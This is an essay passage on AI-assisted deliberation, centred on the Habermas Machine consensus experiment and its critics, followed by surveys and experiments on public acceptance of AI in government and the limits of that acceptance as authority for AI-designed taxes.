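The best-known experiment in using AI to help people deliberate is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2024. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how it works:

1. People in a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
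2. A language model writes a number of statements (32, for example) that try to express common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the statements, and a ranked-choice count of these predictions picks the best ones.
4. The group ranks these statements for real, and members write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement, and the group votes again.

The process takes about 15 minutes. Across all the experiments, the 5,734 participants preferred the AI-generated statements to ones by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards. The team found similar results with 200 people chosen to be representative of the United Kingdom. A preference of 56% is a modest lead, and the essay puts more weight on speed and scale. It relates the system to a dilemma described by the political scientist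 James Fishkin, that mass participation, political equality and serious deliberation are hard to achieve all at once.

The system's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size. After members criticized them, the revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight. People who worry about the tyranny of the majority may welcome this, but it departs from equal influence, and the participants hadn't chosen it.

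Wichers mainly criticizes the researchers for making agreement both the system's goal and the measure of its success. The researchers also picked the questions, so participants couldn't decide what was worth arguing about. Wichers thinks that some values really do conflict, and that democracy is valuable because the losers can keep arguing and may win next time. Sætra has warned that the system could become a "consensus machine" whose statements seem so neutral that people stop examining them. The researchers acknowledged that people may still disagree after deliberating, but their procedure always produces one statement for the group.

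The criticism matters a great deal for taxes. A group might endorse the statement that taxes should be fair without discouraging work, even though half of it wants a top rate of 49% and the other half wants 57%. The system would have found a statement they all accept without helping them choose a rate. It could be more useful to have the model describe the disagreement as clearly as possible, then have an AI policy designer produce the best tax schedule for each side.

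Small groups that meet for 15 minutes also can't replace parties, unions and campaigns, which stay together long enough to watch what a government does. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on AI and democracy for relying on unstated assumptions about how democracy works and for neglecting such lasting publics.

### Whether people accept AI in government

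How many people accept AI in government depends heavily on the question they are asked. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. About two thirds of Spaniards supported the idea, while 69% of people in Britain opposed it. The proposal would remove politicians as well as add AI, so some of the support may have been a protest against politicians.

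In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. About 70% accepted some role for AI in looking for fraud in benefit claims, while about 60% wanted it to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Many people seem comfortable with AI helping to enforce a rule but not with AI making one.

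In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to read about EU decisions made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. Participants rated each arrangement on input, throughput (procedure) and output (results) legitimacy. Politicians deciding alone scored highest on input legitimacy, but politicians working with AI did about as well as politicians alone on throughput and output. Participants tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

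Political circumstances matter too. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* draws on a survey of 703 people in Israel during the crisis over the government's planned judicial reform. People on the left supported AI in government more than people on the right. A right-wing coalition was in power, so some left-wing respondents may have seen AI as a way to limit a government they opposed. If so, their support might fall once their side won.

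These answers are useful evidence of perceived legitimacy, which governments should take seriously because people who reject a tax may avoid paying it. But they can't show that a government has the right to impose an AI-designed tax. Respondents were reacting to a sentence or two about an imaginary system. They had no specific tax to judge and wouldn't have to live with the result. Outside a survey, people may not know that they are accepting anything. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* notes that public authorities have sometimes introduced automated decisions "invisibly".

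Even if an informed 51% of people are happy for an AI system to set their taxes, their support doesn't give the system authority over the other 49%. Estlund's test is whether reasonable people could accept the justification for a decision, which is different from whether they say in a poll that they accept the decision. A government that wants to treat public support as permission has to put an actual tax to a vote, publish who would lose from it, and keep the old tax if voters reject the new one.
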